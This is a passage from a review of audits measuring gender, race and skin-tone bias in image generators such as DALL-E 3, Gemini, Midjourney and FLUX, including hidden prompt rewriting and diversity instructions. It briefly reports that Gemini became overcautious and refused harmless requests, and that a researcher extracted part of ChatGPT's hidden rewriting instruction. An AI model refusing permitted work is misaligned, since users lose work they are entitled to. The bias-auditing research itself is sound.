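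These measurements fit poorly with the race labels. Only four of GPT's figures fell into the three darkest types, so at least 34 of the 38 that DeepFace labelled as Black had skin that measured in the lighter half of the scale. The lighting correction may have brightened dark faces, or DeepFace may have mislabelled some figures. In Gemini's pictures, about 245 figures fell into the three darkest types, but DeepFace labelled only 65 as anything other than white.

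Balestri found that women had darker measured skin than men and suggested that blush and other make-up were partly responsible. Make-up is unlikely to explain the whole gap in measured skin tone between Gemini and GPT, even though Gemini drew far more women. GPT's pictures for "someone" showed mostly women, but had slightly lighter skin on average than its pictures for "a human being", which showed almost only men.

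The choice of scale can reverse a finding about variety. For the prompt "a person", Gemini's figures were darker than GPT's but varied much less on the Monk scale, with a standard deviation of 0.6 compared with 1.5. Balestri also used a palette of eleven shades that interviewers use in surveys, described in PERLA's *The Color Palette*. On that scale, Gemini's figures for the same prompt varied slightly more than GPT's, at 0.95 compared with 0.78. The program matches each skin tone to the nearest shade, so the result depends on where the scale's designers placed the shades.

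The share of white figures is close to Breuer and Keil's finding for DALL-E Mini, where 4% of the people in job pictures were people of colour. Two widely used commercial tools still produced almost uniformly white output in 2026. But Balestri's prompts described people without any context, so the results can't show whether these tools divide jobs by gender or race. Adding a job title could change the gender and race of the people shown.

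### Skin tone in pictures of jobs

Mucher and colleagues measured skin tone in pictures of people in 50 jobs, people from 50 places and people with 50 surnames. They made 100 pictures per prompt with each of three models: Google's Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and FLUX Schnell. Every prompt asked for a plain, ID-style photo, which should reduce differences in lighting. But the researchers averaged all the skin pixels, so shadows could still make a face seem darker.

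Across all the prompts, Imagen produced the lightest and most uniform skin tones. Only 40 of its 15,000 pictures had a skin lightness below 40, while the African group in Lu and colleagues' data averaged 39.6. Stable Diffusion produced the darkest and most varied skin tones. Counting figures by race would miss the differences among those that the AI labeller classified as Black, whose average skin lightness was 31.5 for Stable Diffusion, 48.0 for FLUX and 50.1 for Imagen.

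In FLUX's pictures, Black people tended to have lighter skin when the prompt named a job than when it named a place or surname. Mucher and colleagues found no statistically significant link between lighter skin and better pay among the Black people shown in jobs. Some of the lighter-skinned figures were in jobs that women mostly hold, such as nail technician and nursing assistant.

In pictures of jobs, Imagen and FLUX showed too many white people compared with US census data, while Stable Diffusion showed too few. Stable Diffusion also showed too many Asian people as chief executives and actors but too few as nail technicians. It had the most varied skin tones of the three models but matched the census least closely. About 42% of its job pictures would have to change racial category to match the census, compared with 33% for FLUX and 31% for Imagen.

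Stable Diffusion also produced the most similar faces of the three models, as measured by software that compares facial features. Its pictures of "a person from Oakland" and "a person from Queens" included two with nearly the same face. A generator can vary skin tone between pictures and still draw much the same person.

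## Occupation audits of DALL-E 3 and later commercial tools

Researchers who audit a commercial image generator usually cannot see everything that happens between the prompt they type and the picture they receive. With DALL-E 3, released in October 2023, OpenAI changed many prompts before passing them to the network. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes tests of whether this "prompt expansion" correctly added gender and race to prompts that needed them. An audit of such a tool measures the combined effect of the network and the added text. This reflects what users get, but makes it harder to tell which of the two caused a result.

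### Construction workers and nurses in DALL-E 3

Cordero, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Bias*, made 2,800 images with DALL-E 3 through its API, 100 for each of 28 prompts. Ten prompts named an occupation, loosely defined to include "criminal", ten an activity and eight a personal trait. One researcher labelled perceived gender and race.

| Occupation | Women in images | Women in reality | White people in images | White people in reality |
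|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activist | 62.6% | 59.4% | 37.4% | 50.7% |
| Construction worker | 47.5% | 6.2% | 45.8% | 60.9% |
| Criminal | 6.1% | 6.7% | 68.4% | 69.9% |
| Doctor | 52.5% | 37.1% | 27.3% | 56.2% |
| Dry cleaner | 44.4% | 61.0% | 46.9% | 55.3% |
| Maid | 88.9% | 84.9% | 36.5% | 43.2% |
| Musician | 74.7% | 47.4% | 23.2% | 78.6% |
| Nurse | 60.6% | 87.9% | 29.3% | 80.0% |
| Waiter | 30.3% | 30.4% | 57.6% | 65.1% |

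The table leaves out mechanics because the reported figures for them are almost certainly a copying error. Cordero and colleagues report that 88.9% of mechanics were women, but every gender and race percentage is identical to the one for maids. Their real-world figure of 30.4% women among waiters also looks wrong. Women hold most of these jobs in the US, so 30.4% is probably the share of men.

In the table, only criminals and maids were nearly all one gender. The female shares for doctors and nurses differed by only 8 percentage points, compared with 51 in the real workforce. DALL-E 3 also underrepresented white people relative to their real share in every occupation, though only slightly for criminals.

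The extra racial variety did not match the real workforce. DALL-E 3 drew no Latino construction workers, dry cleaners or waiters, although Latino people hold 22% to 30% of these jobs. More than a quarter of the figures in each job looked Asian, compared with 2% to 7% of real workers. Some of this could be labelling error, because the category Latino is hard to assign by eye and Cordero and colleagues report no check of the labels by a second person.

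The results for personal traits were more uniform. All the "corrupt" people were men and 93% were white, and the figures for "unethical" people were almost as high. Only 5% of the criminals were Black, compared with 26% in the arrest statistics that Cordero and colleagues used. They suspect that OpenAI built in guardrails against the most offensive stereotypes. That would explain why the same tool produced a mixed set of doctors but almost only white men when asked for corrupt people.

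### Mostly men in ChatGPT, an even split in Ideogram

Another audit of DALL-E 3 found almost the opposite for gender. *The Digital Mirror* (Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala, 2025) compared DALL-E 3, used through ChatGPT in March and April 2024, with Ideogram 1.0, a rival commercial generator, used in March 2024. The researchers asked each tool for four pictures of each of 85 jobs and kept those with a visible face, 602 in total. They also generated 167 usable pictures of students and professors.

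The jobs were sorted into five groups by the share of women in each job in the Finnish workforce. The last two columns show the percentage of women in the pictures.

| Women in the Finnish workforce | Ideogram 1.0 | DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90% | 98.3% | 46.8% |
| 60–90% | 64.8% | 8.9% |
| 40–60% | 48.4% | 3.2% |
| 10–40% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Under 10% | 7.6% | 1.8% |

DALL-E 3 overwhelmingly drew men. Its 311 pictures included 39 women, and men were the majority even in pictures of jobs held almost entirely by women. For students and professors, it drew 84 men and 2 women.

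Women appeared in 153 of Ideogram's 291 pictures, and their share fell within the real workforce range in all five groups. Leppälampi and colleagues call this a fair representation. Some jobs were still far from an equal split, with women in 56 of the 57 pictures in the first group. The overall total was nearly even because women and men were distributed across occupations much as they are in the real workforce.

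The two tools portrayed people in similar ways. Across both, 73% of the women smiled, compared with 30% of the men, and 4 of the 192 women had greying hair, compared with 88 of the 410 men.

### German and English job titles

German job titles usually have a masculine form, which speakers also use for mixed groups. A more inclusive alternative is the pair form, which names both genders, as in "Geologen und Geologinnen" for geologists. In *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images*, Böckling, Marquenie and Siegert (2025) tested both forms and the English titles on DALL-E 3 and FLUX.1. They asked for groups of people in 50 scientific and technical jobs and 20 educational and social jobs, with one image per prompt. All three labelled the figures in the images and agreed closely on gender.

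| Women among all figures | DALL-E 3 | FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical jobs, German masculine | 28% | 17% |
| Technical jobs, German pair form | 37% | 47% |
| Technical jobs, English | 28% | 26% |
| Social jobs, German masculine | 47% | 40% |
| Social jobs, German pair form | 46% | 69% |
| Social jobs, English | 53% | 64% |

The pair form, which explicitly mentions women, made a large difference in FLUX.1. In DALL-E 3, it helped somewhat in technical jobs and not at all in social ones. Even though the pair form is partly a request for women, DALL-E 3 still drew nearly two men for every woman in technical jobs.

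Böckling and colleagues report that the pair form had a statistically significant effect in technical jobs for both tools, but their test treats each person depicted as independent, even though DALL-E 3 put about nine people in each picture. If each picture counts as one observation, the 30-point difference in FLUX.1 is still unlikely to be due to chance, but the 9-point difference in DALL-E 3 could plausibly be.

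The figures were much less racially varied than those in Cordero and colleagues' images. Of the 1,612 people DALL-E 3 generated, 156 looked Asian and 21 were other people of colour. Of the 819 figures FLUX.1 generated, 35 were people of colour, none of them Asian. Only two of the 35 came from German prompts.

### Doctors, nurses and hospital executives

Medical researchers have audited how image generators show their own professions. Böckling and colleagues cite a study by Currie and colleagues (2024) in which DALL-E 3 portrayed cardiology as a predominantly white, male field.

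*Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* compared how three tools depicted US hospital executives, including chief executives and chief nursing officers. Each tool generated 400 images.

| | DALL-E | Midjourney | Imagen (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 86.5% | 69.5% | 50.3% |
| White people | 94.5% | 75.0% | 51.5% |

The two raters disagreed about gender in only one of the 1,200 pictures but about race or ethnicity in 176, so the gender figures are more reliable. Even so, labelling errors could hardly explain a 43-point gap between DALL-E and Imagen in the share of white people.

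DALL-E 3's demographic bias varies by medical field. *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence*, a study of critical-care physicians, found that the model drew a smaller share of white men than the real workforce has. The same article cites a study of surgeons in which DALL-E 3 came close to the real demographics, while Midjourney 6.0 and Stable Diffusion 3.0 exaggerated existing imbalances.

*Reinforcing Stereotypes in Health Care Through Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images* reports that ChatGPT and Midjourney 5 always generated women when asked for a nurse taking care of a patient. The published pictures date from April 2024. In Cordero and colleagues' audit, 39% of the nurses DALL-E 3 generated were men.

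Bias in generated images can vary with seniority as well as profession. *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions* tested four widely used generators on staff in anaesthesia, pain medicine and intensive care. Most of the people shown in nearly every role were light-skinned men, and pictures of senior leaders varied the least.

### OpenAI's own measurements

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), published when ChatGPT gained an image generator built into GPT-4o, compares the new generator with DALL-E 3. OpenAI ran each prompt, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person", 20 times and counted how many prompts produced more than one gender, race or skin tone. This measure, which OpenAI calls the "frequency of heterogeneous outputs", is close to a direct test of uniform output.

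| Prompts for one person | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| Prompts that gave both genders | 35% | 46% |
| White people | 90% | 67% |
| Prompts that gave more than one race | 52% | 85% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Prompts that gave more than one skin tone | 61% | 96% |

GPT-4o still showed a single gender in all 20 pictures for 54% of the prompts, but a single race for only 15%. This reversed the pattern in DALL-E Mini's pictures, where race had been more uniform than gender. The comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, because a set of pictures can vary across seven racial categories but only two genders.

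The measure is also easy to satisfy, because one exception in 20 pictures is enough for a prompt to count as varied. A set with 19 men and one woman counts the same as an even split. A generator that draws women 5% of the time would pass for about 64% of prompts.

OpenAI reports entropy on a scale from 0 (all in one category) to 1 (an even spread). For gender, DALL-E 3 scored 0.17 and GPT-4o scored 0.27.

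These scores are also evidence of sorting by gender, assuming that OpenAI calculated entropy for each prompt and then took the average. If GPT-4o had never drawn a majority of women for any prompt, women could have made up at most 13.5% of the people it drew, with an even split on 27% of the prompts and only men on the rest. The actual share was 21%, so GPT-4o must have drawn mostly women for some prompts. The same reasoning applies to DALL-E 3, with a limit of 8.5% and an actual share of 14%.

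Prompts for groups gave more varied results. GPT-4o drew 44% women in groups, and every group prompt produced both genders at least once in 20 runs. Both genders are more likely to appear at least once with group prompts, because 20 pictures of three construction workers contain 60 people.

OpenAI also tested whether its models wrongly varied people's demographics when a prompt implied a particular group. For prompts such as "the founding fathers", the people shown matched OpenAI's expectations 92% of the time in DALL-E 3 and 97% in GPT-4o.

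OpenAI has not kept publishing these figures with each new model. Its *System Card* for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) report how well the safety filters block prohibited images, but neither gives results for gender or race.

### Why the DALL-E 3 results conflict

DALL-E 3 was the most balanced of the five generators in Klassert and colleagues' audit of 151 occupations. It generated about as many women as men. Its average stereotype score was 0.195 out of 0.5, about the level that chance alone could produce in sets of four pictures. With English prompts, 43% of its faces looked white.

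| Audit of DALL-E 3 | Women | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Cordero and colleagues, occupations without mechanics | 52% | 41% |
| Klassert and colleagues | About half | 43% |
| Leppälampi and colleagues | 12.5% | Not counted |
| OpenAI, one-person prompts | 14% | 90% |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance, and the choice of jobs explains only some of them. Cordero and colleagues found women in 47.5% of pictures of construction workers, while Leppälampi and colleagues found one woman in about 55 pictures of jobs held almost entirely by men.

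The results more likely differ because the researchers accessed the model in different ways. Cordero and colleagues used the API, while Leppälampi and colleagues used ChatGPT, where a language model passes the request to DALL-E 3. OpenAI's comparison also used a chat model. Klassert and colleagues note that DALL-E 3 automatically rewrote their prompts. If OpenAI used different rewriting instructions for the API and for ChatGPT, or changed them over time, the same image model could have produced both sets of results. None of these audits tested this directly.

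Klassert and colleagues also asked visitors to their website to compare pictures from two generators at a time. Across 459 comparisons, people rated DALL-E 3 the least biased but the worst on image quality. FLUX.1-dev came first on quality but fourth of five on bias.

### Midjourney and other tools in 2026

The newest occupation audit examines Midjourney. Kamali, Nasiri and Kamali (2026), in *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI*, made two pictures for each of 67 occupations in preparation for a larger image set. One prompt named the job, and the other described it, for example as "someone who helps people in hospital".

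Midjourney drew men in 82% of the pictures when the prompt named the job and 66% when the prompt described the job instead. Thirteen jobs, including firefighter, astronaut and architect, changed from a man to a woman when described, and only two changed the other way. Chance would rarely produce so uneven a split, but a description can also suggest a different job, since someone who helps people in hospital could as easily be a nurse as a doctor. Klassert and colleagues also found less gender bias when they described jobs or asked for groups.

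When the prompt named the job, Midjourney drew women for only 11 of the 67 occupations. US labour statistics give a female share for eight of these, and in seven that share is higher than in the workforce as a whole. The audit has only one picture per job and prompt style, so it can show an overall male default but not whether Midjourney always draws a particular job the same way.

Zhou and colleagues found that an earlier version of Midjourney drew 77% men. Klassert and colleagues found that Midjourney 6.1 drew more than 55% men, so the tool's male default seems to have lasted, though it was milder. The faces from version 6.1 were 70% white with English prompts and 81% white with German ones.

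Other tools draw more women than men. FLUX.1-dev did so across all of Klassert and colleagues' English prompts, although the split was nearly even when the prompt only named one person's job. Balestri found that when prompts named no job, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew mostly women and GPT Image 1.5 mostly men.

There is less evidence about the latest models. Alvero and colleagues tested GPT Image 2, Google's Nano Banana Pro, Midjourney v8 and FLUX.2 on eight occupations, but their main prompts specified gender and ethnicity.

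### How commercial results go out of date

In March 2025, OpenAI replaced DALL-E with GPT-4o's image generator as the default in ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI brings native image generation to ChatGPT*, DALL-E remained available only as a separate option. Anyone who repeated Leppälampi and colleagues' prompts in ChatGPT after that with the default settings would have tested a different model.

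OpenAI announced that replacement, but a company can also change a model's training or its rewriting instructions without changing the product's name. In its GPT-4o addendum, OpenAI said it planned to add more diverse examples to the model's later training over the following months. The published figures may therefore have gone out of date while the name stayed the same.

Results can also differ between users on the same day. OpenAI notes that personalisation settings affect the images, and it hopes to eventually generate people suited to the user's location when a prompt leaves details open. Auditors in Finland and New York could then get different results from the same prompt.

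Researchers can still run old versions of Stable Diffusion, but once a provider withdraws a commercial model, they depend on earlier auditors' records. Leppälampi and colleagues recorded the version and month for both tools. Cordero and colleagues do not date their images, and Kamali and colleagues do not state which version of Midjourney they used for their 67 occupations.

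## Experiments that add diversity instructions to the prompt

Many commercial image tools send the user's prompt to a language model first, and the image model receives the text that comes back. This step, called prompt rewriting, can add a gender or ancestry that the user left out. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, collected original and rewritten prompts from three such tools. One of their examples comes from DALL-E 3 in January 2025:

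1. The original text was "a family".
2. The language model added five people, a different ancestry for each, and a picnic.
3. The final prompt described an East Asian mother, a white father, a Black teenage girl, a South Asian boy and a Middle Eastern toddler in a sunny park.
4. The image model drew its picture from this final prompt.

Rewriting prompts can also reduce variety. Google's Imagen 4 rewrote "a couple" as a man and a woman embracing on a beach, which ruled out a same-sex couple before any image was generated.

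### DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 and Gemini

OpenAI changed DALL-E 2 in July 2022 so that prompts that give no race or gender, such as "firefighter", would produce a wider range of people. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, users were then 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. At most about 8% of users can have said so before the change, since 12 times that share cannot exceed 100%.

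OpenAI said only that it applied the technique "at the system level". NBC News' *No quick fix* reported that Twitter users suspected DALL-E 2 of adding words such as "female" or "Black" to their prompts at random, but OpenAI's announcement did not mention adding words.

OpenAI was more open about DALL-E 3 in 2023. In an early trial, the people in the pictures were mostly white, young and female. OpenAI then changed the instructions ChatGPT follows when rewriting prompts so that it would describe more varied people. The change raised OpenAI's internal score for the rewritten prompts from 60.8 to 64.0. A second round of rewriting by another language model raised the score to as much as 77.1, but OpenAI launched DALL-E 3 without this second step, partly to avoid slowing the product down.

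OpenAI also acknowledged that rewriting could change a prompt's meaning or introduce biases of its own. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human characteristics to nonhuman things.

In December 2023, Derek Leben extracted part of the hidden instruction from ChatGPT, according to an account by Leben and Vincent Conitzer summarised in *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026). The extracted text required the language model to specify each person's gender and ancestry, and to choose among ancestries with "EQUAL probability". The rule disappeared from the instructions the following month.

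Google launched image generation in its Gemini app in early February 2024. Within three weeks, users were sharing historically inaccurate pictures. *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) mentions racially diverse Wehrmacht soldiers and Vikings, and female popes. Google stopped Gemini from generating people on 22 February, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

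The next day, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests. Raghavan did not say whether the tuning changed the prompts, the image model or both, so his statement does not establish that rewriting prompts produced the false pictures.

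### Rewriting in current products

Urman and colleagues found prompt rewriting in Imagen 4 in March 2026 and in OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026. Users usually cannot switch it off. Developers can read the rewritten prompts through the API, but the web versions do not display them. In November 2026, Popular AI reported that OpenAI's Responses API still rewrote image prompts automatically. ChatGPT Images 2.0 has a thinking mode, which OpenAI says can turn a "basic prompt" into a researched and planned picture.

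It is less clear whether these tools still add demographic variety on purpose. OpenAI's system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and ChatGPT Images 2.5 do not describe any instruction about gender or race.

### The same instruction on five generators

A user can also add a diversity instruction by hand. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) tested such an instruction on five generators and five jobs. The plain prompts were short descriptions such as "A CEO in an office". The second version specified a single person, a realistic style, no stereotypes, and diversity of gender and ethnicity "across the batch". Each generator made ten pictures per job with each version, about 500 in total, and at least two people labelled every picture.

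The table gives the percentage of women with the plain prompt, then with the diversity instruction.

| Job | DALL-E 3 | Imagen 4 | FLUX.1-dev | SDXL Turbo | Grok-2 Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 70 → 100 | 50 → 90 | 56 → 33 | 0 → 60 | 0 → 100 |
| Software engineer | 60 → 100 | 0 → 90 | 0 → 43 | 0 → 30 | 0 → 100 |
| Athlete | 90 → 71 | 40 → 100 | 40 → 22 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 10 |
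| Nurse | 30 → 29 | 100 → 40 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Teacher | 70 → 60 | 100 → 100 | 90 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |

With plain prompts, 15 of the 25 image sets showed only one gender, with eight showing only men and seven only women. With the diversity instruction, 13 sets showed only one gender, and in all 13 it was women. The instruction turned three all-male sets into all-female ones, namely Grok-2's chief executives and software engineers and SDXL Turbo's athletes.

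Across the table, the average share of women rose from 52% to 75%. But the average stereotype score, which measures the distance from an even split, hardly changed (37.0 to 36.6), because the instruction mostly replaced one kind of uniform output with another.

The racial mix changed in a similar way. The average share of white people fell from 56% to 15%, and the number of sets with no white people rose from 5 to 11. SDXL Turbo's nurses went from all white to all Black, and its teachers from all white to all Asian. These percentages exclude people the labellers placed in other groups, such as Latino or Middle Eastern.

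The samples are small, with at most ten pictures each. Some percentages, such as 29% and 43%, can only come from seven pictures, so Raza and colleagues must have dropped some of the ten. Even when all ten pictures show women, the true share of women could plausibly be as low as about 74%. But chance cannot explain a change from ten men to ten women.

The prompt's wording may explain some of the overcorrection. Raza and colleagues asked for diversity across a batch, but their published code requests one picture at a time, so the image model has no information about the other nine. If the word "diversity" leads it to draw someone other than the usual white man, it may do so every time. Breuer and Keil had avoided this problem with DALL-E Mini by naming the group they wanted, as in "Black female engineer".

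DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4 also rewrite prompts themselves, so even the plain prompts probably did not reach those two image models unchanged. The test therefore compares two instructions added on top of the systems' own rewriting instructions, which are unknown.

### Assigning attributes to each picture

A language model can avoid the batch problem by writing a separate prompt for every picture. In *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, Peinl (2025) asked ChatGPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral to analyse a prompt for likely biases and write up to four replacements. He then gave the original and rewritten prompts to Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1-dev and a retrained version of SDXL. The test used 41 prompts, with four pictures per version, and produced 2,460 pictures.

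For job prompts on Stable Diffusion 3.5, men made up 61% of the people shown with the original wording and 51% to 56% after the prompts were rewritten. The share of people of colour rose from 25% to between 48% and 57%.

The overall gender balance hides most of the improvement, because the list included both mostly male and mostly female jobs. With the original prompts, the four pictures for each job included no women for eight of the 14 jobs and no men for another four. After rewriting, the rarer gender was missing for seven jobs with Llama, two with Mistral, one with ChatGPT and none with Claude. If a generator drew men and women equally often, about one in eight sets of four pictures would show a single gender, or roughly two of the 14 jobs. Mistral, ChatGPT and Claude therefore did at least about as well as chance would.

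Llama's results were worse partly because it often wrote "diverse" people into the prompt instead of describing anyone in particular. Peinl found that ChatGPT and Claude more often wrote specific, visible details. Some language models also changed a request for one person into a request for a diverse group, which adds variety but doesn't produce the picture the user wanted.

Peinl also tried five prompts of the kind that had caused trouble for Gemini. The language models handled most of them correctly, but Mistral's rewritten prompts specified women in three of four pictures of a king of England, and ChatGPT's specified a female pope. Rewriting caused more problems in long, detailed prompts, and in one case it removed the gun from a prompt for a soldier with a gun.

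Rewriting prompts also takes time. On Peinl's university system, a large language model took about 20 seconds to do the rewriting for a batch of images, which SDXL then generated in 14 seconds. Smaller language models took less than a second, but the one he tried for this purpose, Phi-4, repeatedly added "diverse representation" to prompts for pictures of one person.

Another method, *DebiasPI* (Bonna, Huang and colleagues, 2024), counts how many pictures of each gender are still needed. The user sets a target, such as 50 women and 50 men, and DALL-E 3 chooses a gender for each picture. Each choice lowers that gender's remaining total by one, and once a total reaches zero, DALL-E 3 must choose the other gender. The final mix is guaranteed only if the pictures match these choices, so the program can also check them with separate software.

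Controlling one attribute can shift others. When Bonna and colleagues asked DALL-E 3 to balance race, the gender balance improved but skin tones became less varied.

### Measuring too little and too much diversity

The Gemini pictures showed over-diversity, which means demographic variety that is implausible in context. Friedrich and colleagues built a test called DivBench to measure both this and under-diversity, the lack of variety that most bias audits look for.

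DivBench has 60 prompts. Twenty leave gender and race open, such as "CEO" and "farmer". Another twenty imply a gender, such as "pope" and "nun", and the last twenty imply a race, such as "samurai" and "Maasai person". Each generator makes 100 pictures per prompt, and an AI model labels them using two genders and four racial groups.

Friedrich and colleagues compare the categories that appear in the pictures with those that should appear:

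- Precision = correct categories drawn ÷ all categories drawn. Over-diversity lowers it.
- Recall = correct categories drawn ÷ all categories expected. Under-diversity lowers it.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It is high only when both scores are high.

For gender, two failures would score as follows:

| Prompt | Expected | Drawn | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
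| "pope" | Men | Men and women | 50% | 100% | 67% |
| "CEO" | Men and women | Men | 100% | 50% | 67% |

F1 gives equal weight to errors such as a false historical picture and an all-male set of executives. Someone who considers one worse than the other could rank the same generators differently. The formulas also count which categories appear, not how evenly they appear, so high recall does not show that a set is balanced.

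Almost all the generators had high precision and much lower recall. Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 3.5, FLUX, Imagen 3 and DALL-E 3 rarely drew the wrong kind of person but often left out people who should have appeared. Adobe Firefly was the exception, with the best recall and F1 but more over-diversity than the others. According to Popular AI, an Adobe forum user complained in September 2025 that Firefly mixed ethnicities in historical illustrations despite explicit instructions.

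Friedrich and colleagues then tried three remedies on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The first steered each picture towards a randomly chosen gender and race, regardless of the prompt. The second used the language model Llama 3 to identify which attributes the prompt did not specify and steered only those. The third also used Llama 3, but wrote the chosen attributes into the prompt.

This last method, prompt rewriting, had the highest precision, recall and F1 of the three methods, and scored higher than Firefly and unmodified Stable Diffusion 3.5 on all three measures. It could improve precision as well as recall because it also spelled out attributes that the prompt only implied. An image model may not reliably generate a man for "pope", but it can when the prompt includes "male". Random steering increased variety but produced more implausible people.

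DivBench is small, and some of its answers are debatable. For instance, it lists "Olympic medal winner" among the prompts with an assigned race. The remedies were also tested on only one image model, so their ranking may not hold for others.

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) examined how diversity instructions affect the accuracy of images of historical events. Two earlier methods of adding diversity reduced the accuracy of the people's demographics by an average of 11.03%. The paper proposes adding historical facts to the instructions before the model generates the image.

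### Which mix of people to aim for

Google and OpenAI both accept that an image generator should follow explicit requests. Raghavan wrote that Gemini should draw "a Black teacher in a classroom" as asked. OpenAI expects GPT-4o's image generator to follow the attributes a user specifies, even if the result is historically inaccurate. The dispute is about prompts that don't specify gender or race.

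One position is that the pictures should match the real population or workforce. Peinl defines bias as an unfair departure from population statistics, and criticises other research for assuming without argument that an equal split is desirable. He points out that women make up more than half of doctors in Germany but less than 3% of professional firefighters, so an even split is much closer to reality for doctors than for firefighters. He also doesn't want tools to show more women as criminals than the statistics support.

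But the right statistics depend on the country and year, and do not exist for many prompts. Matching them also reproduces existing inequalities. A tool that drew women as 3% of firefighters would still show only men in about 89% of sets of four pictures.

Others prefer an equal mix, so that a tool does not repeat the workforce's imbalance in every new set of pictures. Peinl accepts this argument for well-paid jobs and leadership roles, since men and women each make up about half of the population. For race, each group's share of an equal mix depends on the number of categories. White people would make up 25% of the pictures with DivBench's four groups, but 14% with OpenAI's seven. Neither figure matches the population of every country where people use these tools.

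A third position is that image generators should follow the prompt and add nothing. Popular AI argues that users have to spend time correcting changes they didn't ask for. One user reported that a character's ethnicity kept changing between storyboard pictures. Popular AI also cites an experiment in which 1,891 people tried to reproduce target pictures. Automatically rewriting their prompts reduced DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 by 58% on that task, though the figure is for rewriting in general, not for diversity instructions.

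This position is strongest for detailed prompts, because rewriting can damage them. When a short prompt is left unchanged, the image model still assigns a gender and race, based on its training data. In OpenAI's early trial of DALL-E 3, such prompts produced mostly young white women.

OpenAI wants its images to show a wider range of people than the most common demographics, but it has not committed to a fixed target and has written that no single "correct" balance exists. Peinl suggests country-specific defaults that users can edit, which would let people choose between these positions.

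### Separating the rewriting step from the image model

A company can change a tool's pictures by editing the instructions for rewriting users' prompts, without changing the image model. If an audit finds more women in a tool's pictures of engineers than a year earlier, the difference may come from those instructions rather than from the model.

Urman and colleagues isolated the effect of prompt rewriting by giving SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2, which don't rewrite prompts, both the original prompts and versions rewritten by GPT-Image-1.5's language model. They kept all other settings the same. The prompts described everyday scenes in the US, the UK, Australia and India. Software then wrote descriptions of the resulting images.

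The rewritten prompts produced more stereotyped scenes. For Australia, "kangaroo" and "outback" became distinctive terms only after rewriting. A country's pictures also repeated the same few distinctive features more often, with a score for this repetition rising from 0.75 to 0.86 on SDXL Lightning and from 0.85 to 0.98 on FLUX.2. India was a partial exception, because the image models added markers such as bindis even without rewritten prompts. The test covered national cultures, and Urman and colleagues suggest repeating it for gender stereotypes in jobs.

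Downloadable models can have a similar hidden step. Qwen-Image and several other recent models use a language model to interpret the prompt under a fixed instruction, and the image network works from the numbers it produces. Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, removed this instruction and found weaker gender associations in those numbers. They also replaced it with instructions that a language model wrote for each prompt, which asked for variety only in attributes the user had not specified. This reduced bias at every level of prompt detail they tested, while Qwen-Image's prompt-following score fell only from 0.877 to 0.874.

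Several details support the idea that audits of DALL-E 3 conflict because of prompt rewriting. OpenAI warned in 2023 that ChatGPT and the API sometimes had different safeguards and could give different results. ChatGPT's instructions no longer included the "equal probability" rule when Leppälampi and colleagues ran their tests in March and April 2024. Yet the API was still assigning a range of ancestries in January 2025, at least for the prompt "a family". This fits the finding by Cordero and colleagues of far fewer white people through the API than OpenAI found through a chat model.

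The results for gender are harder to explain. DALL-E 3 drew mostly women without added diversity in OpenAI's early trial, so dropping the diversity rule should not by itself have led to the mostly male pictures that Leppälampi and colleagues found. The early testers' requests may have differed from a list of jobs, or ChatGPT may have added men when it rewrote the prompts. Auditors could settle this by reading the rewritten prompts, but only if the provider releases them. xAI also rewrites image prompts, and since about March 2026 its API has returned an empty field in place of the rewritten text.

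## Whether results from different audits can be compared

Hidden prompt rewriting can change an audit's results even when the image model stays the same. The auditors' choices can also change the results, and teams that tested DALL-E Mini mostly made different choices from teams that tested later systems. If one audit finds only men in pictures of a job and a later one finds 85% men, the generator may have improved, or the second team may have looked at more pictures.

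### Sample size and the list of jobs

Small samples make a generator look more uniform than it is. Suppose a generator draws women in 10% of its pictures for each of 20 jobs. An audit with nine pictures per job, like Breuer and Keil's, would find about eight all-male jobs on average. An audit with 100 pictures per job would almost certainly find none. Anyone who compared the two counts would wrongly conclude that the generator had changed a lot. The average female share is safer to compare, because it would be about 10% in both audits.

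Percentages from different audits can also measure different things. García-Ull and Melero-Lázaro, whose paper names DALL-E 2 but gives the web address of the DALL-E Mini app, write that 37.8% of their images depict "full stereotypes of men". That figure is actually the share of jobs (14 of 37) for which every picture showed a man. Gupta and Brown counted 70% men in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's pictures, so comparing the two percentages would wrongly make the older generator look more balanced.

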